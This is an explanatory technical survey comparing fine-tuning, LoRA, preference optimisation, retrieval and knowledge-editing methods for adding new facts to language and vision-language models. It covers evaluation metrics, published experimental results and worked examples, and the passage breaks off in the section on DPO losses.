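# Fine-tuning, preference optimisation, retrieval and knowledge editing compared as ways to add new facts to language and vision-language models

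## What counts as adding a fact, and how success is measured

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it on a large body of documents that ends at some date, so it has no record of later events, and some of what it learned goes out of date as officeholders change and companies merge. Training a new model for every such change costs too much, so researchers look for cheaper ways to add facts to an existing one. They train the model further on examples, train it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, supply the fact along with the question, or alter the model with dedicated knowledge-editing tools. An injected fact is one that someone deliberately adds in any of these ways after the original training. The same methods apply to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures.

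### Weights, prompts and pictures

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, with which its layers turn input into output. During training, the model uses the preceding tokens of a text to assign a probability to every token that could come next. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the true next token more probable, by minimising −log p(next token | preceding tokens) summed over the text. This procedure does not set aside a place for facts. A model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because weights that make "Paris" more probable there predict the training text better.

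It is only partly clear where in the weights such a fact is stored. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence that the feed-forward layers work like a lookup table. A pattern in the input, such as a person's name, activates a "key", and the matching "value" raises the probability of certain next tokens. The survey also cites researchers who doubt that these units store knowledge in any ordinary sense. Methods that edit individual weights depend on the lookup-table account being at least roughly right.

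The prompt is the text the model receives when asked a question. The model processes this text without changing its weights, so a fact in the prompt has no effect on the next conversation unless someone includes it again.

A vision-language model combines a language model with an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a series of vectors. Usually an adapter, sometimes a single linear map, projects those vectors into the space where the language model represents its tokens, and the language model then processes the picture and question together. Answering a question about a picture therefore takes two steps. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and the question of which country it is in. The model must recognise the glacier, then recall that it is in Argentina.

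The second step can fail even when the first succeeds. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) kept only questions that a model answered correctly when it had both the picture and the name of the thing pictured, then removed one of the two. Seven models averaged 84.7% correct with the name alone and 42.1% with the picture alone. Venhoff and colleagues suggest a reason. A language model does much of its recall in early layers, at the position of the subject's name, but in the weaker vision-language models a recognisable subject emerges from the picture only in the middle layers, too late for the early layers to use it. When they copied early-layer outputs from the text-only model into three of these weaker models, they recovered 35% of the lost accuracy, compared with 16% when they copied to random positions.

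The gap does not appear in every model. In the same study, 11 of 14 models recalled less from pictures than their text-only counterparts did from names, but the two Gemma 3 models showed no loss and the largest Qwen2.5-VL model gained slightly. Recall from pictures is also not always the main bottleneck. *GraphSeer* (2026) tested the newer Qwen3.5-27B on two benchmarks, where it named the pictured entity for 35% and 47% of the queries, and its answers from the photograph were scored correct for 6% and 11%. Adding the entity's name to the question raised those scores only to 8% and 14%, so on most of the failed queries the model either could not answer from the name either or gave an answer rejected by the strict scoring rule, which accepted only held-out answers.

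### Unknown and updated facts

An added fact is unknown if the model had no earlier answer, and updated if it must replace an answer the model already gives. *MMKU-Bench* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of picture questions, includes an example of each. The unknown fact is a video game's release date, announced after the model's training, and the updated fact is an animal's habitat, which changes from Canada to Germany.

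The habitat change is invented. Benchmark builders like invented updates because no training document can have contained the new answer, and they can produce as many as they need. These updates are somewhat artificial, since real changes tend to be more plausible than random ones. Whether a fact is unknown also has to be checked for each model. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) point out in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* that on ZsRE, an older and widely used set of questions, unedited models often already give the supposedly new answer a high score. An injection method then gets credit for a fact the model already had.

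The distinction between new and updated facts matters for measurement because a model can also get an updated fact wrong by repeating the old answer. The model either gives the right date for the game or does not. Asked about the animal, it may say Germany, still say Canada, or give an answer unrelated to both, such as the "South America" that Fu and colleagues saw.

### Where the fact ends up

A new fact can end up in one of four places. Full fine-tuning and weight editing both put it in the model's original weights. Full fine-tuning is further training that may change every weight, while weight editing computes a targeted change to a few weight matrices. LoRA freezes the original weights and puts the fact in small low-rank matrices that are added to them and trained. Preference optimisation, which makes a chosen answer more likely relative to a rejected one, can change either the original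 weights or the LoRA matrices. Retrieval searches a document store at question time and adds the results to the prompt. Memory editing leaves the original weights unchanged and stores facts in an added component.

Three of the formulas below follow *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2025). M is the model, x the question, θ the original weights, K the document store and R the search.

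| Place | Methods | How the answer arises |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Full fine-tuning, preference optimisation, weight editing (MEMIT, AlphaEdit) | M(x; θ + Δθ), with Δθ the change to the weights |
| Small added matrices | LoRA | M(x; θ, φ), with φ the trained matrices |
| The prompt | Retrieval | M(x, R(x, K); θ) |
| A side memory | Memory editing (GRACE, WISE, MEMOIR) | M(x; θ) by default; stored entries take effect when the question resembles an injected fact |

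The boundaries between these methods are not sharp. *Decoupled Mixture-of-Experts for Parametric Knowledge Injection* (2026), for instance, turns documents into added modules that a router switches on only when the base model appears to lack the knowledge.

*MedKIT* (2026), a comparison of 12 methods, divides them more coarsely into those that modify parameters and those that keep the base model frozen, because the frozen ones cannot directly alter unrelated knowledge. Freezing the weights preserves what they contain, but a model's answers can still change, because an irrelevant passage in the prompt can mislead it. When Pohl and colleagues listed the new facts in front of every input, scores on unrelated language tasks fell as the list grew, and fell further than after weight editing with MEMIT.

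### Scoring the answer

The simplest measure is cover exact match (CEM), which is 1 if the output contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Researchers report the share of outputs that score 1.

Word-level F1 looks at the whole output. In the version that Fu and colleagues use, the scorer turns the output and the correct answer into sets of words and counts the words they share. Precision P is that count divided by the number of words in the output, recall R is the count divided by the number of words in the answer, and

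F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the correct answer is "Germany" and the output is "The updated habitat of this bird is Germany". The answer appears in the output, so CEM is 1. One of the output's eight words matches the answer, so precision is 1/8. The answer's only word is in the output, so recall is 1. F1 is therefore (2 × 1/8 × 1) / (1/8 + 1) = 2/9, or about 0.22. If the output had been just "Germany", F1 would have been 1.

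F1 thus gives a correct answer a lower score when it is written as a full sentence. It can also give a high score to a wrong answer that shares most of its words with the right one. If the answer is "15 November 2025" and the output is "14 November 2025", CEM is 0 but F1 is 2/3, three times the score of the correct sentence about the bird. A high CEM with a low F1 usually means the outputs are correct answers with extra words around them, and a low CEM with a higher F1 suggests they contain only part of the answer.

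CEM can count an answer as correct when the right string appears for the wrong reason. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking where the Italian statesman Alcide De Gasperi worked, with "Rome" as the injected answer. The model wrote about parliament and party, then moved on to his biography and stated that he was born in Rome, which was scored as a success. In their tests, such false matches became more common once outputs ran past about 30 tokens. A second language model acting as judge can catch some of them, but judges vary in accuracy. On 200 hand-rated answers, a 32-billion-parameter judge was right 90–96% of the time, string matching 88–92%, and a 7-billion-parameter judge only 63–76%.

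Updated facts are also scored by the outdated-answer rate, the share of outputs that still contain the old answer. It is CEM computed with "Canada" as the target instead of "Germany". The two rates need not add up to 100%, since "South America" scores 0 on both and "It moved from Canada to Germany" scores 1 on both.

### Asking more than the injected question

A model that can only repeat one sentence has gained little, so benchmarks also test it with reworded and related questions. Paraphrase accuracy, which the editing literature calls generality or generalisation, is the share of reworded questions that get the new answer. For example, *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) injects a fact using "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and tests it with "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" Multi-hop questions require the model to combine the injected fact with another.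 After an update to who is prime minister of the United Kingdom, the model should also give a new answer when asked who the British prime minister's spouse is.

Locality is how far answers about unrelated facts stay the same after an injection. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, define it as the share of unrelated questions on which the model gives the same answer before and after. Many benchmarks instead compare the edited model's answers with reference answers, which the unedited model may not have given either. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, put 2,000 of ZsRE's locality questions to an unedited Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Only about 33% of its answers agreed in substance with the reference, and only 0.5% of those matched its exact wording. An injection with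 no side effects would therefore score close to zero under exact matching. Liu and colleagues propose measuring how much editing changes the model's output probabilities, which requires no reference answer.

Retention is how well earlier injected facts survive later injections. Wang and colleagues call it retainability and define it as the average change in accuracy from one injection to the next. The intermediate accuracies cancel in this average, so after n injections it equals (final accuracy − first accuracy) / (n − 1), which does not show which facts were lost or when. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) uses a more informative procedure, injecting facts in batches and retesting the earlier batches after each new one.

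### Free generation and teacher forcing

All of these scores depend on how the tester gets an answer from the model. In free generation, the model receives the question and writes the answer itself, basing each new token on those it has already produced. An early mistake therefore carries through the rest of the answer, as it would in normal use.

Under teacher forcing, the scorer feeds the model the correct earlier tokens and checks only whether it would pick the correct next one. The technique comes from training, where it makes sense, but in testing it reveals part of the answer. Suppose a model should now say that a researcher works at the "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" but still predicts the old answer, the "Illinois Institute of Technology". If each word is one token, the model gets the first token wrong. The scorer then supplies "Massachusetts", which makes the other three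 tokens easy to predict, so the model scores three out of four even though the update failed. Liu and colleagues tested a Llama model on ZsRE questions where its own answer differed from the reference answer, and it still got 37.6% of the answer tokens right under teacher forcing.

Teacher forcing also fixes the length of the answer, which hides what the model would have written next. Yang and colleagues report about 96% success under the usual editing tests but 38.5% under ordinary question answering. Researchers are slowly moving towards free generation. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses it as a core measure, while *KLOD* (2026) keeps teacher forcing for its main results and adds a free-generation check on 500 cases.

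### Why scores from different benchmarks do not rank

If one paper reports 80% for one method and another paper reports 60% for a different method, the first method is not necessarily better. At least four things other than the methods can produce such a difference.

Measured success depends partly on the wording of the test question. A benchmark may repeat the injected question, paraphrase it, or replace the subject's name with a picture. Ashok and colleagues found that using a picture alone halved accuracy. The number of facts also matters. Pohl and colleagues found that listing new facts in the prompt worked well with up to 64 facts, but performance then collapsed on two datasets because the rest no longer fitted into the model's input. Results also depend on whether facts are injected together or one at a time. Yang and colleagues found that MEMIT did best with all facts in one batch,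 while a fine-tuning method did best with one fact at a time.

Changing only the scoring rule can reverse a ranking of methods. Pohl and colleagues injected facts from CounterFact, a set of invented updates, into the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and scored the same methods in two ways. When the test was whether the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, MEMIT came first with 0.866, ahead of listing the facts in the prompt with 0.794. When the model had to write the new answer freely, listing the facts in the prompt came first with 0.511, ahead of MEMIT with 0.462. GPT-J is small and old, and the order of the methods may well differ on current models.

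The baseline score, before any facts are added, also varies between benchmarks. Under free generation, the unedited GPT-J scored 0.066 on ZsRE and 0.200 on CounterFact. On RippleEdits, which also tests things the model should still know, it scored 0.543, higher than after injection with any of the four methods tested.

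## Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning and LoRA both continue a model's training on new examples, using the same kind of loss as before. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, while LoRA changes only the small matrices it adds to the model.

### One update on one fact

Suppose the animal in the habitat example is a bird called the ash warbler (an invented name), and the training sentence is "The ash warbler lives in Germany". Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which *KLOD* gives in this form:

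L(θ) = −(1/|T|) Σ log p(correct token at t | preceding tokens; θ), summed over the positions t in T

Here θ stands for the weights and T for the token positions included in the loss. T usually covers only the answer when training on question-answer pairs, and it covers every token when training on raw text.

Suppose also that "Germany" is a single token, and that after "The ash warbler lives in" the model gives it a probability of 2% and gives "Canada" 70%. The loss at that position is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. The model computes these probabilities by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by their sum. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. This is −0.98 for "Germany", +0.70 for "Canada", and close to zero for each of the thousands of tokens that share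 the remaining 28%. If training could change every score by exactly the negative of its derivative, "Germany" would rise to about 8%, "Canada" would fall to 51%, and the loss would drop to about 2.5.

In this example, the combined share of all the other tokens would rise from 28% to 41%, although the sentence has nothing to do with them. *KLOD* attributes much of the damage from fine-tuning to the fact that the loss depends only on the correct token's probability and does not constrain how the rest is divided. The loss also keeps rewarding increases in that probability when the answer is already almost certain. Over thousands of facts, these side effects can add up and disturb unrelated answers.

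Training cannot set the scores directly, because they result from the weights. The optimiser passes the derivative back through the layers and adjusts each weight matrix on the way. Take a layer that turns an input vector x into Wx. For a single token position, plain gradient descent changes its matrix by

ΔW = −η δ xᵀ,

where δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. If another text reaches the same layer as the vector x′, its output shifts by −η δ (x · x′). The shift is large if x′ resembles x and zero if the two vectors are at right angles. Real updates add up many such terms, and common optimisers rescale them, but the dependence on similarity remains.

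### Other wordings and the reverse question

The update therefore helps with a reworded question only to the extent that the model represents that question like the training sentence. It may help with "What is the ash warbler's habitat?" but not with "Where should a birdwatcher go to see an ash warbler?" The loss does not penalise this failure, since it is just as low for a model that has memorised one string of words as for a model that can use the fact. The update can also spread too far. If a sentence about a different warbler is similar enough to the training sentence, the model may start to place that bird in Germany too.

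Questions that reverse the order of the fact are harder still. "Which warbler lives in Germany?" requires the model to produce the name after seeing the country, whereas training raised the probability of the country after the name. Training on raw text does not help, even though the loss then covers the name as well, because the name comes first and the model predicts it without having seen "Germany". Models trained on "A is B" do not recall "B is A", a failure that Berglund and colleagues called the reversal curse. *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) mentions a related weakness, in which models trained on a fact buried in a long document fail to recall it when asked directly. It is therefore safest to train on both orders if the model needs to recall the fact in both directions.

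### What LoRA changes

For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains a matrix B with d rows and r columns and a matrix A with r rows and k columns. The layer then uses

W + (α/r)BA

in place of W. The developer chooses the rank r, which is much smaller than d and k, and the constant α, which scales the added term.

A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights, and full fine-tuning can change all of them. At rank 64, A and B have 64 × 4096 = 262,144 entries each, so LoRA trains 524,288 numbers, about 3% as many. At rank 8 it trains 65,536, or 0.4%. After training, the developer can add the product of A and B to W once, and the model then runs as fast as it did before fine-tuning.

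The low rank restricts the changes that training can make. A reduces the layer's 4,096 input numbers to 64, and the correction depends only on those 64. At least 4,032 input dimensions therefore have no effect on the correction, and the layer's output is unchanged for any input x with Ax = 0. The correction also lies within a space of at most 64 dimensions. A single fact fits easily, since the update −ηδxᵀ for one token has rank one, but thousands of facts have to share the same few directions. The rank does not limit the size of the correction, however, so large numbers in A and B can still disturb many answers.

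Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*. QLoRA applies LoRA to a frozen model stored at reduced numerical precision to save memory. They took facts about places in 14 small cities from OpenStreetMap, such as the road nearest to a school, and replaced every name with a code so that the model could not already know the answers. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,938 question-answer examples for 100 epochs (passes through the data), then tested it on 900 reworded questions about the same facts. Before fine-tuning, the model got about 10% of these right, roughly the rate of guessing. They measured what the model retained with five standard benchmarks of coding, instruction following, truthfulness, general knowledge and reasoning.

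The table shows averages over five runs, each evaluated at the saved checkpoint whose accuracy on reworded questions was closest to 95%.

| Training | Accuracy on reworded questions | Share of general performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 76.1% | 96.9% |
| QLoRA, rank 8 | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| QLoRA, rank 16 | 93.3% | 89.9% |
| QLoRA, rank 32 | 94.6% | 73.3% |
| QLoRA, rank 64 | 90.4% | 38.8% |

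As the rank rose from 8 to 32, the model learned more facts but lost more of its general ability. Rank 64 was worse than rank 32 on both measures. Zheng and colleagues found the same trade-off with ordinary LoRA on a smaller Qwen3 model, so the reduced precision of QLoRA is not the cause. In their tests, raising the rank from 8 to 32 increased accuracy on reworded questions from 76% to 86% and lowered the average benchmark score from 57.0% to 40.2%.

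The first row of the table is harder to interpret because Zheng and colleagues chose the learning rate with the lowest training loss for each method, and this rate was ten times higher for QLoRA than for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning may look less disruptive here partly because its steps were smaller. In their experiment with mathematics problems, QLoRA at ranks 16 and 32 lost only about 2 points of general performance. They suggest that mathematics training builds on skills the model already has, while new facts require more disruptive changes. That is plausible, but the mathematics runs also used a QLoRA learning rate 20 times lower and a single epoch, which may also help explain the small loss.

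An older comparison favours LoRA. In *Time Sensitive Knowledge Editing through Efficient Finetuning*, Ge, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-7B on 1,388 facts that had really changed, such as new chief executives. Full fine-tuning and LoRA both got 99.0% of the facts right. Full fine-tuning was slightly ahead on paraphrases, with 98.9% against 97.3%, but LoRA scored higher on facts that do not change over time, with 54.1 against 45.3. The choice of layers mattered more than the choice between the two methods. LoRA on the attention layers alone, which combine information from different positions in the text, reached only 44% on LLaMA-7B, though it reached 99% on two other models. Across the two studies, whether LoRA is safer than full fine-tuning depends on the rank, the learning rate and the layers.

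### The form of the training data

How well a model learns a fact depends heavily on whether the training data presents it in an article, in a question with its answer, or in dozens of rephrasings. Zhao and colleagues first used LoRA to train Gemini 1.5 Pro for 40 epochs on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, covering events later than the model's original training data. They then asked it exam-style questions, such as what heat index a Philippine town had recorded on 28 April 2024, and it got only 11% right. When they used fine-tuning to teach ten tones of voice, a judge model matched 96.3% of the answers to the right tone.

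To find out what separates the two cases, Zhao and colleagues varied the conditions one at a time, fine-tuning nearly 700 models and running six tests on each. Each model was trained on 20, 200 or 4,000 facts, presented as question-answer pairs, longer conversations, role-play, encyclopaedia-style articles or worked reasoning. Every format used about 10,000 characters per fact. They kept only test questions that a model answered correctly five times out of five with the information in its prompt, so impossible questions could not cause a low score.

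Question-answer pairs were the best training format for nearly every test, and articles were among the worst. Models trained on question-answer pairs were even better at filling in blanks in articles than models trained on articles. The exception was multi-step reasoning questions, where training on worked reasoning helped most but accuracy stayed low.

Zhao and colleagues have no firm explanation for why articles worked less well, since every format contained about the same amount of information. The reason may be how the loss is computed. Most of the tokens that the model learns to predict in an article are not the answer to any question, and the words before a fact are unlike those of a question about it.

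Numbers were also harder to learn than categories. A typical wrong answer had the right order of magnitude, such as 912 donors instead of 578. Accuracy fell roughly as a power law as the number of facts grew, even though the amount of training grew in proportion. It made little difference whether a fact concerned a real entity, a fictional one or a character that the model was to play. The tone experiment seems to have succeeded because a tone is a small amount of non-numerical information that the model learns and shows in the same format. The Gemini 1.5 models date from 2024, and newer ones may score higher throughout, but the two sizes tested showed the same patterns.

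Many developers have documents to add but no questions about them. Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, using 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024, 468 questions about them, and Llama-2-7B, whose training data ended in 2022. They trained the model for two epochs on the articles alone, or on the articles plus 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 rounds of generated variations. In one method, they asked a language model for plain paraphrases. In another, they used four prompts to request a version simple enough for a toddler, one in the style of Wikipedia, a terse and difficult one, and a set of questions and answers.

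Training on the articles alone improved accuracy modestly. Adding variations raised it steadily with both methods, and the four prompts raised it more than plain paraphrases did. At its best, the four-prompt method came within a few points of the accuracy the model reached when given the right article along with the question. Question-answer variations alone did better than the three rephrasing styles together, consistent with Zhao and colleagues' findings. Part of that advantage may be an artefact, because GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and many of the variations, so some training questions may have resembled test questions even though none was identical. When Llama-2-7B wrote its own variations, leaving out the question-answer prompt reduced accuracy less than it did with GPT-4o's. Llama-2-7B's plain paraphrases worked as well as GPT-4o's, so a developer does not necessarily need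 a stronger model to prepare the data.

These experiments do not cleanly separate the effect of varied wording from that of repetition. Over two epochs, the model sees each article's content 82 times if the training data includes 40 paraphrases, but only twice, in about 30 weight updates altogether, if it includes the articles alone. No run repeated the original text 82 times for comparison. The 11% result suggests that repetition would not have been enough, since Gemini was trained on its articles 40 times and still failed the questions. Varied wording therefore probably accounts for much of the improvement, though the two studies used different models and texts. Synthetic document fine-tuning extends this idea by training on many generated documents that treat the fact as common knowledge.

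Training on more text also changes the model more. Abonizio and colleagues tracked accuracy on seven older benchmarks and found that it rose slightly after a little training, then tended to fall as the number of training tokens grew. They suspect the early rise comes from how they scored multiple-choice questions, which may favour models recently trained on next-token prediction.

### Answers in the model's own words

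Fine-tuning usually trains a model on answers it didn't write, which *MIXSD* (2026) identifies as a cause of forgetting. An answer can contain a new name the model has to learn, along with phrasing it would never have chosen, and standard fine-tuning forces it to imitate both. Before fine-tuning, the model gave a probability below 0.034% to 27–42% of the tokens in the training answers for two sets of facts.

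The proposed method, MixSD, has the model write its own training answers, a form of self-distillation. It builds each answer one token at a time from two versions of the same prompt:

1. One version includes the correct answer and an instruction to use it. The other contains only the question.
2. For each new token, the method uses the prompt with the answer with probability 1 − λ, and the plain prompt with probability λ.
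3. It appends the resulting token to the text so far, and both versions continue from there.
4. A rule-based check tests whether the finished text gives the right answer. If not, the method tries again up to ten times, then drops the example.

The model then trains on these texts with the ordinary loss. The texts still contain the new names, but at λ = 0.3 only 4–8% of their tokens are that improbable.

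For the main test, the researchers invented a small world of people, places and organisations and trained Qwen3 models on questions about it. With standard fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model recalled 100% of the facts, but its average on five benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 72.2% to 46.1%. With MixSD at λ = 0.3, it recalled 99% and averaged 70.0%. At λ = 0.5 it recalled 97% with no drop in its benchmark average, and at λ = 0.7 recall fell to 73%. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, had larger benchmark losses. Its average fell from 56.5% to 14.3% with standard fine-tuning and to 39.9% with MixSD at λ = 0.3.

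After standard fine-tuning on a larger version of the invented world, about half of the small model's wrong answers to general-knowledge questions contained names from that world. In one case a model answered an arithmetic question with "Ormavel Valley". Nearly all the other errors were one-line answers in the style of the training data, without any reasoning. After MixSD, most errors were like those of the original model.

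These results seem to contradict Zheng and colleagues, whose fully fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 kept 97% of its general performance. In *MIXSD*, a related model of the same size fell from 82.6% to 43.2%. The choice of benchmarks may explain much of the difference, because none of Zheng and colleagues' benchmarks is devoted to mathematics. The *MIXSD* model's coding scores hardly changed and its general knowledge fell by about 10 points, but its accuracy on school mathematics problems dropped from 92.6% to 23.4%. Such problems need several written steps, and the training had taught the model to answer in one line.

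MixSD's near-perfect recall was measured on the training questions, so it does not show that the model can answer reworded versions. The method also taught fewer facts than standard fine-tuning in a more realistic test. After one epoch on 4,326 real trivia questions, the 8-billion-parameter model answered about 9% of them with MixSD and 16.8% with standard fine-tuning. Its general performance was up to 70.0% with MixSD and 30.4% with standard fine-tuning, so the choice depends on how much general ability a developer will give up for extra facts.

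### Fine-tuning as an editing baseline

Research on knowledge editing long treated fine-tuning as a weak baseline. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that it looked weak because of how researchers ran it. In editing studies, researchers usually train the model on one fact until it has learned it, then move to the next and never return, which Yang and colleagues call depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first. It goes through all the facts several times in shuffled order and averages each update over a small batch.

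One study compared two training orders for four existing fine-tuning methods, keeping everything else the same. It used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of invented updates, ZsRE and CounterFact. Changing the order raised the success rate of FT-M, which trains one part of the network on the full answer, from 41–80% to at least 99.7% in every combination of model and dataset. AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant that spreads its parameters unevenly over the matrices, rose from 3–9% to 89–97%. The other two methods stayed near zero in either order. One trains only on the last token of the answer, and the other allows too few weights to change.

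In a further test, Yang and colleagues found that a Llama 3 model trained depth-first forgot earlier facts as it learned later ones. They split 1,000 facts into five groups, and by the time the model had finished the last group, its success on the first had fallen to 51%. With breadth-first training, all five groups ended between 97% and 99%. Using larger batches also reduced the damage to general performance.

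They also compared different places in the network and found that training almost any single layer could install the facts, which counts against the idea that each fact has one location. The final method, LocFT-BF, trains a single matrix in the Llama and Qwen models and one whole layer in Mistral 7B, chosen to disturb general performance as little as possible. After 3,000 ZsRE updates to Llama 3, scored by free generation, LocFT-BF had a success rate of 99.0%, compared with 66.7% for the best specialised editor. It scored 75.8% on paraphrases, and the model's average on five general benchmarks was 57.0%, almost the same as before training. Full fine-tuning did better on paraphrases, with 87.6%, but the general average fell to 40.4%. That damage varied greatly between models. On the same facts, Mistral 7B dropped from 44.8% to 16.1%, while Qwen2.5-7B lost nothing.

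*Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (Gangadhar and Stratos, 2024) had already shown that ordinary fine-tuning, with two small changes, could match or beat specialised editors at adding many facts at once. The wording of prompts also matters. LocFT-BF with Qwen2.5-7B scored only 11.8% on CounterFact's "reworded" test, which puts an irrelevant sentence before the original prompt. Adding five randomly prefixed copies of each prompt to the training data raised the score to 44.9%.

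The claim holds for installing facts, but less well for side effects. *KLOD* reran LocFT-BF with 3,000 facts and the same choice of matrix and again found success rates above 99%, though under teacher forcing. Yang and colleagues had replaced the usual test of locality with the general benchmarks, which they considered more rigorous. But a model can stay good at arithmetic and translation while its answers about other facts change. In the rerun on CounterFact, Llama 3 kept only 1.9% of its earlier answers to unrelated prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B kept 8.1%. On ZsRE they kept 51% and 69%. Llama 3's general performance also fell in the CounterFact run, from 62.1% to 41.9%, where the original study had reported almost no change.

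*KLOD* proposes a competing method, which gives its authors a reason to look for weaknesses, but the method's results support their diagnosis. The method is itself a form of fine-tuning, but its loss stops raising the answer's probability once it reaches 85% and penalises changes to the other tokens' relative probabilities. On CounterFact, it raised Llama 3's locality from 1.9% to 44.8% with the same success rate, though it did somewhat worse on paraphrases. Much of the collateral change therefore seems to come from the plain cross-entropy loss rather than from fine-tuning itself.

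Breadth-first training also requires all the facts to be available together. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), facts arrive strictly one at a time, and one of the baselines trains a new rank-8 LoRA for each fact and merges it into the model. Fine-tuning degraded rapidly in this depth-first setting, which Yang and colleagues consider a mistake. For a stream of facts, they propose storing every fact and retraining on the growing collection, or collecting new facts into small batches. This is reasonable for most uses, but fine-tuning then needs access to past training data.

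### Fine-tuning and hallucination

For a time, the main warning against adding facts this way was that it makes models hallucinate, or confidently state false things. The standard reference is Gekhman and colleagues' *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They fine-tuned a model on a mix of questions it could already answer and questions it could not. The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly. As it learned them, its errors about things it had learned before fine-tuning increased linearly.

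Later experiments confirmed the effect and narrowed down its cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), accuracy on known facts that were absent from the training data first rose to 93% as the model got used to the question format. It then fell by about 15 points while the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers left out the unknown facts, so the errors in this test came from new facts interfering with old ones, not from fine-tuning itself. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found a similar pattern when models learned about new individuals. Performance on the earlier individuals dropped quickly, well before the models had learned the new ones, and mixing old examples into the training data only partly prevented the drop.

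Interference could also explain why names from the invented world appeared where they didn't belong in the MixSD experiment. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a study in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. The formula for ΔW predicts this effect when different inputs have similar internal vectors.

One family of remedies limits fine-tuning to what the model already knows, and *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares several versions of it. This approach is sensible for teaching a model a format or a manner of answering, but it does not help with adding facts the model doesn't know, because it removes the examples that contain them.

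## Preference optimisation

Preference optimisation trains a model on both an answer it should give and one it should not, and widens the gap in probability between them. Fine-tuning uses only the first. Researchers developed preference optimisation to bring chatbots' replies closer to what people prefer. It is a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a separate model to score replies. The method is appealing for updating facts because the old answer is the one a developer wants to suppress.

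### Turning a fact into a pair

Each training example consists of a question, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. For the ash warbler, the question would be where the bird lives, the chosen answer "Germany" and the rejected answer "Canada". When a fact is new to the model, there is no old answer to reject, so the developer needs a wrong answer instead. Fu and colleagues used both outdated facts and wrong outputs from the model as rejected answers. For the video game, the rejected answer could be whatever release date the model makes up before training.

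The rejected answer should be false but otherwise differ little from the chosen one. If the chosen answer is "Germany" and the rejected one is a long sentence about Canada, the model can lower the loss by learning to write short answers. If a developer samples the rejected answer from the model without checking it, that answer may be correct.

### The four losses

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) and simple preference optimisation (SimPO) followed in 2024.

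In the formulas below, ℓ⁺ is the log-probability the model assigns to the chosen answer, ℓ⁻ is the same for the rejected answer, and n⁺ and n⁻ are their lengths in tokens. DPO also needs a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model made before this training, whose log-probabilities for the same two answers are r⁺ and r⁻. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises from 0 to 1, so −log σ(z) is large when z is very negative and approaches zero as z grows.

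| Loss | Formula | Reference model | Likelihood term for the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(β[(ℓ⁺ − r⁺) − (ℓ⁻ − r⁻)]) | Yes | No |
| CPO | −log σ(β[ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻]) − αℓ⁺ | No | Yes |
| ORPO | −ℓ⁺/n⁺ − λ log σ(log odds⁺ − log odds⁻) | No | Yes |
| SimPO | −log σ(β[ℓ⁺/n⁺ − ℓ⁻/n⁻] − γ) | No | No |

DPO measures how much the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities has changed since training began. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. DPO needs a second copy of the model in memory, which the other three losses do not. ORPO compares odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the average probability per token (the exponential of ℓ/n). SimPO also averages over tokens, so that an answer's length matters less, and γ sets the margin by which the chosen answer should outscore the rejected one.

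The likelihood terms in CPO and ORPO are the ordinary fine-tuning loss, −log p(chosen answer), up to a constant, so both methods are fine-tuning with a preference term added.

### When only the old answer moves

The main weakness of DPO for adding facts is that its loss depends only on the gap. Suppose the new answer starts with a log-probability of −8, or about 0.0003, and the old answer with −1, or about 0.37. During training the old answer falls to −12 while the new one stays at −8. The gap has moved by

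(−8 − (−8)) − (−12 − (−1)) = 11.

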